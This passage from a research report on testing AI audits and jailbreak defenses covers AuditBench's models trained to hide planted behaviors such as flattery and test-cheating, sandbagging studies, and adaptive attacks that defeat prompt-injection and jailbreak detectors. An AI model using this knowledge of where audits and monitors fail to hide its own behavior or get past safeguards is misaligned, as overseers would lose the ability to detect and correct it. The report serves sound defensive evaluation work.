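To test such a lead blind, the researchers would have to freeze the improved method and try it on new models whose status the searchers don't know. An audit report should therefore give the date when the searchers learned the answers and mark every later analysis.

### AuditBench

To address the shortage of models and searchers, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models and used a language model as the searcher. The searcher starts each run with no memory of earlier runs, so researchers can repeat the search as often as they like.

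Researchers planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behavior in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that demonstrate the behavior or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, either by showing it replies that reveal nothing or by a stronger method that also penalized confessions. These combinations produced four versions of the model for each behavior.

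The searcher was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one additional tool. After a fixed amount of investigation, it submitted ten guesses, and an automated judge counted the run as a success if any of them matched the planted behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each model and tool. These are some of the success rates over all models, in percent:

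| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3 |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 |
| Prefilling, user-message sampling or text completion, run by the agent itself | 34.5–35.0 |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6 |
| User-message sampling, with a helper model | 53.2 |
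| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0 |

In prefilling, the agent supplies the opening words of the model's reply. In text completion, it has the model continue raw text outside the chat format. The helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results together. These rates measure how often the agent finds a behavior. They don't measure false alarms, because nine wrong guesses carried no penalty and every model had a planted behavior.

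Tools that provide good evidence often failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it. First, agents don't use some tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without the helper, they never tried it. Second, tools can distract agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. Third, agents can fail to draw the right conclusion from the evidence. One model had learned to cheat on coding tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

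This last reason also explains why analysis after unblinding makes a tool look more useful than it is. People who know that the model cheats on tests will recognize the programming-contest features as a clue. People who don't know this see those features among many others, and the features could point to many different behaviors. To learn whether a tool helps, designers should therefore measure whether searchers reach the right answer with it, not whether its output looks relevant to someone who has already seen the answer.

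AuditBench also has a leak of the kind that affects tests on withheld families. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, covering six of the behaviors, and included those behaviors in their results. In one of their two showcase examples, which comes from these models, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs by chat alone and in eight of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The other example is cleaner evidence because its behavior was not among the six. With user-message sampling and the helper, the agent discovered the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely did so by chat alone.

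### Are planted failures easier to find?

How Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model affected the agent's success rate about as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs against models trained on documents with weaker concealment training, but in only 22.2% against models trained on demonstrations with stronger concealment training. Tools that read activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by about four points on the models with stronger concealment training.

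If the method of planting matters this much, a problem that arises during ordinary training might be harder to find than any of these planted failures. Researchers normally plant failures through narrow fine-tuning, a short period of extra training only on material about one behavior. In ordinary training, the relevant examples would be scattered among a huge amount of unrelated material.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) provides the best direct evidence that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces. The researchers ran 33 models with planted behaviors, along with their originals, on random web text and subtracted the activations on the first five tokens. The differences revealed the planted behavior even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the differences corresponded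 to words such as "culinary", and adding the differences to the model's activations made it write recipes in reply to unrelated requests. An agent with this information identified the general subject of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the model, and specific details over 30 times as well.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the model overfits because all its training examples share one theme. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, but the model sometimes learned the behavior less well.

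Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found this remedy, mixing in unrelated data, less dependable. They planted three harmless habits, such as favoring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, in two small models with about a billion parameters each. They used seven training methods and adjusted each one so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, because a model that shows its habit more often might be easier to audit for that reason alone. In eight comparisons on one of the models, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the habit harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two and made little difference in four.

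They also tried two constructions that are closer to ordinary training or avoid its most artificial features. In one, they rewrote part of the data from the model's original training so that it fitted the habit. In the other, they trained a fresh model on replies from a model that already had the habit. The table shows how often an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to the correct habit:

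| How the model acquired the habit | Correct, in percent |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models, average | 41.1 |
| Original training data rewritten to fit the habit | 10.8 |
| Replies of a model trained on demonstrations | 28.9 |
| Replies of a model trained on documents | 21.7 |
| Replies of a model trained afterward on pairs of better and worse replies | 6.0 |

This is strong evidence that the detection rate for planted behaviors depends on how they were planted, and fairly good evidence that the usual methods make detection too easy. It applies directly only to small models with trivial habits, and rewriting the training data is still a form of planting. Most of the successes also required comparison with the original model, which auditors of a new model often won't have. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks plant each behavior in many ways and ensure that the models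 show it equally strongly.

The objection also applies to Anthropic's 2025 audit. Sheshadri and colleagues took the idea of training on invented documents from that audit, and models trained this way were the easiest to audit in AuditBench. The success of three of the four teams in Anthropic's audit may therefore overstate how well they would have done on an objective that arose on its own.

But planted behaviors aren't always easier to find. Taylor and colleagues note that their planters trained models directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might, which can make a model harder to catch than one that became deceptive by accident. A model that had to work out for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning. But they expect that such a model might resist the one-example training that worked well on Cedar. How hard a planted failure is to find depends on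 what the planters were trying to imitate, so a single set of planted models can't represent natural failures in general.

### Testing explanations on natural behavior

Researchers can avoid planting failures by studying things a model already does. But nobody knows the true cause of a natural behavior, so there is no known answer to check an explanation against. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the explanation's predictions instead. If the explanation is right, removing the cause it identifies from the prompt should change the behavior.

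The CHIVE program runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 replies to each. A language model looks for unexpected behavior in the replies. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collects new replies and records how often the behavior still occurs. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 replies. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although it didn't use them as a maximum and minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30 replies.

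Each experiment becomes a claim that a particular edit changes the behavior. Karvonen and colleagues count the claim as true if the edit changed the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. The false claims are hard to dismiss because each one is an explanation the agent chose to test. The label comes from the measured replies, so it doesn't depend on whether the agent's explanation was right.

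They used these claims to test three tools that read activations: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a model that describes activations in words. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, was given a conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true, either from the text alone or with up to five uses of a tool. None of the tools improved its predictions on either of the two models tested. The result held with two other predictors and after an automated overnight search for better prompts and settings.

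Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier audits to where the cause of the behavior lies. After narrow fine-tuning, a planted behavior often shows up as a concept that is active in the model but absent from the prompt, so auditors can find it by looking for whatever doesn't belong. Karvonen and colleagues say this also works on the models from Anthropic's 2025 audit. The natural behaviors in their own test were caused by something in the prompt. The tools usually reported both that part of the prompt and the behavior, but hardly ever that one caused the other. Verbal descriptions stated the cause for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit changed the behavior.

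The comparison with planted behaviors isn't quite fair, because the tasks differ as well as the origin of the behavior. AuditBench agents had to discover what was wrong, while the predictor was given the behavior and a suggested cause and only had to judge the link between them. A tool might help searchers notice a problem without helping them choose between explanations. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the difference in tasks matters much. They looked at four published cases in which researchers had used such a tool to find the cause of a strange behavior. In each, a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone.

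The method also covers less than a blind audit. Anyone who can edit the prompt can run the experiment without the tool, so the test is a stand-in for cases where no such check exists, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. The test includes only behaviors that the screening model noticed and whose causes show up when someone edits the prompt. Neither the test nor the failures that users report after release can show how often problems are missed, so testers still need planted behaviors. Running the same prompt-editing test on models with planted behaviors could separate the effect of the task from the effect of planting, because only the origin of the behavior would differ.

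## Calculating and wording the result

Taylor and colleagues declined to give a quantitative guarantee because their audit covered only ten models. For a claim about new attack families, the sample size is the number of families withheld. Most tests withhold only a few, although the sample can look much larger because each family can supply hundreds of prompts.

### Why families are the sample

Suppose a team tests a frozen defense on 12 withheld families with 500 prompts each, and the defense stops all 6,000 attacks. To find an upper limit on the miss rate, the team can ask how high the true rate p could be before a clean result became unlikely. With n independent trials and a 5% cutoff:

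(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Counting each prompt as a trial gives an n of 6,000 and a limit of about 0.05%, which applies to further prompts from the same 12 families. The limit on the chance that the next family gets through is about 22%, because each family then counts as one trial and n is 12.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for ordinary benchmarks. It calculates uncertainty differently for benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) and generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions).

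Biologists call the equivalent mistake pseudoreplication. In *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) found it in 46% of the 200 published animal experiments they checked. They give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice, and weighs one male and one female five times each. The ten measurements can't answer the question because they come from only one animal of each sex. Similarly, five hundred prompts from one attack family measure a defense's performance on that family precisely but provide little evidence about its performance on other families.

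The table gives the 95% upper limit on the share of new families that would get through, depending on how many families the team tested and how many the defense missed:

| Families tested | None missed | One missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 8 | 31% | 47% |
| 12 | 22% | 34% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |

AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract hidden instructions, was tested on only four withheld families. Even if it scored perfectly on all four, half of all new families could still get through.

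Nuclear engineers also use the figure of 59. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, describe a common method that runs a simulation 59 times to find a value that covers 95% of outcomes with 95% confidence. They warn that the method tends to overstate the risk. One failure raises the number of trials needed from 59 to 93.

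Some testers put 2.5% in each tail instead of 5% in one. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, does this for defenses that decide by vote. With 12 clean families, the two-tailed convention raises the limit from 22% to 26%, so a report should state which convention it uses.

### Partly related prompts and partly related families

Prompts in a family aren't identical, so counting 500 of them as a single observation can discard information. Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as 1 + ρ(m − 1). Here m is the number of observations per group, and ρ is how strongly observations in the same group resemble each other, from 0 to 1. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent prompts. For the 6,000 prompts, that is 6,000 if ρ is 0, about 118 if ρ is 0.1, and 12 if ρ is 1.

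A team with a perfect result can't estimate ρ, because every prompt has the same outcome. The usual error bars fail for the same reason. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the standard error when questions are grouped. On one reading test with several questions per passage, this standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one, but on a test with no misses the formula gives zero. Without evidence about ρ, the safe choice is to use the number of families, not prompts, as the sample size.

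When the defense misses some attacks, testers can measure the spread between families, but the estimate can be unreliable when there are few families. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for methods that correct for grouping. With 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) likewise warns against using the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found this kind of error in typical evaluations of language models, with standard errors 40% to 60% too small. For a dozen families, an exact calculation from the number of missed families is safer than an error bar around an average.

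Families can also be related to each other, in which case even the number of families is too high. Timm and colleagues correct for near-duplicate jailbreaks with this formula:

N_eff = (Σ w)² / (wᵀ R w)

The vector w holds the weight of each jailbreak, and R holds the similarity of each pair, measured as the share of building blocks they have in common. Testers could use the same formula for families. Twelve unrelated families with equal weights count as 12. If they were four methods, each in three nearly identical versions, they would count as four, and the limit after a clean test would rise from 22% to 53%.

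Testing on several models doesn't add families either. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) treat an attack method applied to a particular model as one source, which suits their purpose because they want to detect when a stream of attacks no longer matches any known source. For a claim about new attack methods, 12 families tested on four models still count as 12.

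### What the limit assumes

The 22% limit holds if the 12 tested families and the next one are random draws from the same population. An engineer who runs a simulation 59 times can ensure this by drawing the inputs at random from a chosen distribution, but nobody can draw at random from attacks that don't exist yet. Testers can make the assumption more plausible by varying the families they use, but they can't verify it.

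Attackers who choose their attacks break the assumption even if the population stays the same. Suppose a team tested 59 families without a miss, and that 5% of new families would get through. An attacker who tries 14 new families has a 51% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.95¹⁴), and can then use it for every attempt. At a true rate of 22%, three tries give about the same chance. An attacker who studies the defense can do better still by designing a family to exploit it. The limit therefore applies to a new family that arises independently of the defense, and a report should include this caveat next to the figure.

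*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several safeguards against two automated attack methods, and its results show how much the choice of family can matter. One safeguard, a filter, let through 3% of attempts by a genetic search, which mutates and recombines earlier attacks, but 19% of attempts by a language model that wrote its own attacks. The language model did better even though it used a median of 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. Another safeguard, a prompt that encourages refusals, was weaker against the genetic search, which succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 7% for the language model. A test using only the genetic search would have made the filter look nearly unbreakable, but an attacker who could choose would have used the language model.

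Critics can also say that the limit is too pessimistic, because a good defense tested on four families gets a worse figure than a mediocre one tested on 59. Drug regulators have accepted a similar problem. When no patient in a trial has a particular side effect, they use the rule of three, which sets the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety specialists, notes that this can make some side effects look more common than they are. The limit depends on the size of the test as well as the quality of the defense, so it isn't an estimate of how often new families get through. If every rate is treated as equally likely before the test, and none of 12 families gets through, the chance that the next one will is 1 in 14, or about 7%. A report can give both figures as long as it labels them.

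### Four detectors, four models and 12 families

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, show why a single average isn't enough. They tested four model-internal detectors of jailbreaks:

- MTK, which Zhang and colleagues designed, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful example prompts. It flags prompts whose nearest neighbors change from layer to layer in an unusual way.
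- GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients with those of safe and unsafe examples.
- HiddenDetect measures how closely a prompt's activations match a pattern associated with refusal.
- A linear probe learns to separate the activations of MTK's harmless and harmful examples.

For comparison, they added a filter that uses only the text and flags passages to which a language model assigns low probability. They tested everything on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, all small chat models, using static attacks from 12 families of published jailbreaks. MTK and the probe had only plain harmful requests as harmful examples, so neither could learn from jailbreaks, although the designers of these detectors could have read about the 12 families.

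#### Thresholds set on the wrong harmless text

Tehabsim and colleagues first set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured false alarms on harmless messages from ToxicChat, which consists of real users' prompts, and repeated the test with thresholds set on other ToxicChat messages. These are the results on Llama 2, in percent:

| Detector | False alarms on real users, curated threshold | Attacks caught, curated threshold | Attacks caught, real-user threshold |
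|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6 | 96.5 | 57.0 |
| Linear probe | 19.8 | 95.4 | 70.5 |
| GradSafe | 7.8 | 77.5 | 69.7 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8 | 62.0 | 48.8 |
| Text filter | 16.2 | 34.3 | 25.2 |

With the curated threshold, MTK seemed to catch nearly all attacks, but it also flagged almost a quarter of real users' harmless messages. With a threshold that kept false alarms near 5%, it caught 57% of attacks. Across the four models, MTK's false-alarm rate on ToxicChat ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%.

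Some overshoot would be normal, because a threshold set on only 200 prompts can give a false-alarm rate of about 9% by chance. That could explain the 7.8% for GradSafe and HiddenDetect on Llama 2, but most of the other cases were above 9%. On a second collection of real users' messages, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target. Setting MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave fewer false alarms than setting it on Dolly, so the kind of text mattered more than the amount. Dolly also supplied some of the harmless examples for MTK and the probe, which probably made them score other Dolly prompts as especially safe.

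#### High AUROC and low detection

The next table gives MTK's results with thresholds set on real users' messages to flag 5%. Apart from the AUROC column, the figures are percentages:

| Attack family | AUROC, Llama 2 | Caught, Llama 2 | Caught, Llama 3 | Caught, Mistral | Caught, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (template and optimized string) | 0.942 | 11.4 | 0.2 | 100.0 | 2.6 |
| nanoGCG (optimized string) | 0.914 | 42.9 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 92.2 |
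| Zulu (translation) | 0.902 | 3.4 | 75.2 | 68.8 | 10.8 |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 0.969 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 10.8 | 74.4 |
| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 0.922 | 58.4 | 86.2 | 12.4 | 78.8 |
| IJP (jailbreaks that people shared online) | 0.981 | 96.3 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 72.5 |
| JailJudge (prompts from a benchmark) | 0.895 | 54.8 | 87.6 | 55.0 | 51.2 |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 0.936 | 76.8 | 82.8 | 90.6 | 72.6 |
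| TAP (repeated rewriting) | 0.944 | 80.0 | 92.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| PAP, written by GPT-3.5 (persuasion) | 0.949 | 73.7 | 68.4 | 36.8 | 52.6 |
| PAP, written by GPT-4 (persuasion) | 0.951 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 59.1 | 47.7 |
| PAP, written by Llama 2 (persuasion) | 0.916 | 24.3 | 40.5 | 32.4 | 27.0 |
| Average over families | 0.935 | 57.0 | 74.2 | 60.8 | 55.4 |
| False alarms on real users | – | 5.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

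On Llama 2, MTK has an AUROC of 0.942 against SAA but caught only 11.4% of SAA prompts. Most SAA prompts score higher than the great majority of harmless messages but just below the few that set the threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues let the false-alarm rate rise from 5.4% to 7.6%, or from 27 to 38 of their 500 harmless messages, MTK caught every SAA prompt.

This jump is also a reason to count attack families instead of prompts. The SAA prompts score so close together that the detector catches nearly all of them or nearly none. The 500 original SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request with different strings attached, so Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 more, each with a different request. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama 2, 0.7% on Llama 3 and 1.8% on Vicuna, close to the original figures. The new prompts made the sample look broader, but they used the same kind of attack.

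Based on Tehabsim and colleagues' descriptions, the 12 families contain about eight kinds of attack, since two add optimized strings, two rely on repeated rewriting and three rely on persuasion. Although nanoGCG and SAA both add an optimized string, MTK caught 95.2% of nanoGCG attacks and only 0.2% of SAA attacks on Llama 3, so sharing a mechanism didn't make them one family for this detector.

The average of 57.0% on Llama 2 is accurate to within about three percentage points for these 12 families. As an estimate for similar families, it has a much wider range, roughly 37% to 77%, because results vary between families. Tehabsim and colleagues acknowledge that their error bars cover only the families they tested.

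#### A 1% false-alarm rate

A 5% false-alarm rate is high for a product with many users, so Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the test at 1%. The best internal detector, the linear probe on Llama 3, caught an average of 41.6% of attacks over the 12 families. MTK averaged between 12.5% and 36.9%, depending on the model, although its AUROC was never below 0.912. GradSafe on Vicuna caught 9.8% of SAA attacks, and no other combination of detector and model caught more than 0.4%.

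The text filter caught all of SAA on three models at this setting, because a string of nonsense is easy to recognize. Its average detection rate over all families was at most 17.1%, so it would be weak on its own but useful alongside an internal detector.

Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate takes many harmless messages. With 500, a 1% rate means five false alarms, but a detector that produces five could have a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless messages with no false alarms.

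#### Results from one build

MTK picks its example prompts at random, so each build is slightly different. Tehabsim and colleagues ran the released code with 50 random seeds per model. Average AUROC changed little, but detection of individual families could change completely. On Mistral, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100%, even when they kept the test prompts fixed and changed only the examples. Each build missed more than 80% of at least one family with 50 or more prompts.

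The seeds that Zhang and colleagues released did unusually well, ranking first by average AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why. A reader who saw only those seeds would have overestimated how well a typical seed performs. On Mistral, the released seed caught all of SAA, while the median over the 50 seeds was 30.3%.

Small flaws in the examples can also affect the result. On Llama 2, three badly formatted prompts among the harmful examples often ranked close to SAA prompts, and builds that included more of them had a higher AUROC on SAA.

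#### Adding examples of a missed family

A designer who saw these results might simply add SAA prompts to the examples. To test this, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 harmful examples with prompts in the style of SAA. They kept these separate from the SAA prompts in the test and reset the threshold after each change. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught, averaged over three builds:

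| Model | SAA: original examples | SAA: ordinary replacement | SAA: SAA-style replacement | Other 11 families: original examples | Other 11 families: ordinary replacement | Other 11 families: SAA-style replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 70.6 | 61.0 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 |
| Mistral | 43.8 | 35.7 | 32.4 | 47.2 | 41.7 | 9.5 |
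| Vicuna | 1.1 | 0.9 | 100.0 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 49.2 |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the new examples raised detection of SAA to 100% and lowered average detection of the other families by about six or seven points. On Llama 2, detection of the other families was no lower than with the ordinary replacement, so the SAA examples themselves did not reduce it. On Mistral, detection fell slightly for SAA and from 47.2% to 9.5% for the other families. A retest on SAA alone would not have shown the drop in detection of the other families.

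These results come from small, fairly old models, and Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect to some of them, so they don't present the figures as a ranking of detectors. The figures also count attack prompts caught, not harm prevented. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies that an automated judge had labeled harmful and found that only three contained harmful help that someone could act on.

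### What to put in the results table

A results table should have a row for each family, with its kind of attack, the number of prompts and distinct requests, the attack success rate without the defense, and the detection rate at false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%. AUROC can go in an extra column. Below the families, the table should give the average and name the worst family, since the worst can differ between models. For MTK, it was Zulu on Llama 2, SAA on Llama 3 and Vicuna, and AutoDAN on Mistral.

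Testers should measure the false-alarm rate on traffic that resembles real use and report it beside the target rate. If they have only a curated collection, they should say so, since MTK's false-alarm rate on real users was up to 5.4 times its target. If building the defense involves chance, they should build it several times and report the median and range for each attack family. If rebuilding would take too much compute, they should say that the figures describe one build.

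Miller recommends comparing two systems on the same test by calculating the difference on each item and then averaging, because items that are hard for one system are usually hard for the other. Here, each attack family is one item. Suppose a new version catches more attacks than the old one in nine of 12 families and fewer in the other three. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 15% of the time, and one at least as uneven as ten to two would happen about 4% of the time.

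### Matching the wording to the evidence

Each of the four claims a team can make about a defense needs its own evidence, and each has its own sample:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What to count | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works on new examples of known families | A random split, with shared requests and near-copies kept on one side | Distinct attacks | "It caught 97% of new attacks from the eight families used to build it." |
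| It works on withheld families | A frozen defense, unseen clusters and a list of possible leaks | Clusters of families | "It stopped 11 of 12 withheld families." |
| It works against attackers who study it | Adaptive attacks by several methods and by people, with full knowledge of the defense | Independent teams and their effort | "Two teams that knew the design failed to break it in 400 hours each." |
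| It works against later attacks | Results on attacks that first appeared after the design freeze | New families and months observed | "It stopped five of the six new families reported in the six months after the freeze." |

Testers shouldn't use evidence from one row to support the claim in another. A 99.9% detection rate on a random split doesn't justify the claim "robust to novel attacks".

The claim "no attack succeeded" needs particular care because its meaning depends on how hard the attackers tried and how many attack families they used. Medical reviewers have the same problem with claims such as "the drug was safe". *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long.

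Zhang and colleagues wrote that MTK "generalizes well across diverse jailbreak attacks", with an average AUROC of 0.94 over ten attacks on Llama 2 and no jailbreak data in its construction. Tehabsim and colleagues got 0.935 over their 12 families, so the number holds up. The word "generalizes" still suggests more than an AUROC can support. Using the new results, a writer could correct the sentence in stages:

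1. Replace the general verb with what the test covered. "On Llama 2, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.935 over 12 families of published jailbreaks."

2. Replace AUROC with a detection rate, and give the false-alarm rate on real traffic. "On Llama 2, the detector caught 57% of attacks, averaged over 12 families of published jailbreaks, while flagging 5.4% of real users' harmless messages."

3. Add the variation between families. "It caught more than half of the attacks in eight families, but only 11% and 3% in the two worst."

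4. Add what this implies for new families, along with the assumption. "If new families are like these 12, the detector could catch fewer than half of the attacks in as many as 61% of them." This limit counts the four families in which the detector caught less than half. A team should fix that criterion in its registered test plan.

5. Add what the test left out. "The attacks were not adapted to the detector. The results come from the released build, which ranked second by average AUROC among builds with 50 random seeds."

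If an abstract has room for only one sentence, "On Llama 2, the detector caught between 3% and 96% of attacks, depending on the family, at a 5.4% false-alarm rate" would be better than the original, because readers can see that some attacks get through almost every time.

### A checklist for authors and reviewers

Existing guidance covers parts of this. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a template developers can fill in, and *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, sets out general principles for reporting evaluations. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover safeguard testing or the interpretation of results.

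The checklist below is for tests on withheld attack families. Authors can use the left column to see what to report, and reviewers can use the right column when an item is missing. A missing item narrows the claim a report can support but doesn't make the test worthless.

| What to report | What a reviewer should assume if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Which of the four claims the test supports | Only the claim about new examples of known families |
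| How the testers grouped attacks, and the number of clusters | Some families are variants of one another, so the sample is smaller than it looks |
| Which families the designers used, read about or saw results on | No family was fully withheld |
| The date of the design freeze and any later changes | The designers adjusted the defense after seeing results |
| How many final tests the team ran, with all the results | The published result is the best of several |
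| Each family's success rate without the defense | Some attacks would have failed anyway |
| Each family's result, with the worst family named | The average hides at least one family that gets through |
| What counts as a missed family, and when the team decided | The team chose the criterion to fit the result |
| The number of missed families, the upper limit with its confidence level, and the assumption behind it | The result applies only to the families tested |
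| Detection at 1% and 5% false alarms | Detection is poor at any threshold people would accept |
| The false-alarm rate on realistic traffic, and the number of harmless inputs | The real rate is several times the stated one |
| The median and range over repeated builds | The figures come from a favorable build |
| What adaptive attackers knew, which methods they used, and their attempts and hours | Nobody who understood the defense tried to break it |
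| How the testers judged success, and how many judgments a person checked | The success rate could be wrong in either direction |

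## Following a defense after publication

Designers can't read about an attack that doesn't exist yet or tune a defense to it, and it can't be in a base model's training data. Attacks created after the design freeze therefore avoid the leaks a custodian has to guard against, and they resemble unforeseen failures more closely than any attack a tester can withhold. Testing against them is also the only way to get direct evidence that a defense works against later attacks.

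A recent attack may be of a known kind. Nasr and colleagues reviewed the attacks their automated search had found against recent defenses and saw encodings, other languages and disguises such as fake system logs, but no strategy that seemed completely new. Most attacks on published defenses also come from researchers who set out to break them, so a success reflects targeting as well as novelty. Anyone following a defense should therefore record when each attack was made, when its family first became public, and whether the attacker was targeting that defense.

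### Image defenses, 2017 to 2020

Defenses for image classifiers have the longest record of testing after publication. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, from seven papers published the previous year. They broke all ten with attacks designed for each method. Many of the methods also failed against an attacker who knew nothing about them.

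A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers claimed they withstood attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the nine worked mainly by giving attackers missing or misleading gradients, which stops a gradient-based attack without removing the errors it looks for. Attacks that worked around this defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, while staying within each designer's limits on image changes. Under attack, four of the seven classified no images correctly, and the partially defeated one still classified 55% correctly.

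According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses whose designers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But for the 13 defenses they studied, the designers' tests were not a reliable guide to what an outsider would find. Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13, and most were no more robust than a baseline model. The successful attacks used only known tools and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Designers had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

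### Eight defenses for AI agents

Research on language models repeated much of this history. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defenses for agents that read text an attacker may have written. Three detect injections, one trains the model further, and four change the agent's input, for instance by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. They gave the attacker full access to the agent and the defense. For each defense, the attacker optimized a string of text to add to the planted instruction.

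Every defense ended with an attack success rate above 50% on each model it was tested on. One detector had flagged 61% of the original injections, but it flagged only 1% of the optimized ones against one model and 10% against the other. Two of the defenses were meant specifically to stop optimized strings. One filters out improbable text and the other paraphrases it. For these, Zhan and colleagues compared strings optimized without regard to the defense with strings optimized against it. The figures are attack success rates in percent:

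| Defense | Model | String that ignores the defense | String optimized against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | Vicuna 7B | 24 | 76 |
| Filter for improbable text | Llama 3 8B | 22 | 61 |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna 7B | 53 | 79 |
| Paraphrasing | Llama 3 8B | 8 | 54 |

Without any defense, the plain injections succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna and 9% on Llama 3. The optimized attacks succeeded far more often than 9% against every defended version of Llama 3, but they also overcame the model's own resistance, so the comparison doesn't show that the defenses weakened the model. A fair baseline would use an equally strong attack on the undefended model.

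The test used only 100 cases built on 16 user scenarios, so a measured rate of 54% could reflect a true rate somewhat below half. Both models were small, and Zhan and colleagues didn't try combinations of defenses or measure how much each defense interfered with ordinary use. Still, a defense with a reported attack success rate of 8% under one optimized string and a rate of 54% under another gives its users little protection from an attacker who studies it.

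### "The Attacker Moves Second"

The broadest study of this kind is the one in which Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 published defenses. It came out in October 2025, and they presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They matched the attack method to the defense. Most designers had originally reported success rates near zero, and these were the new results:

| Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
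|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%. RPO: 98% |
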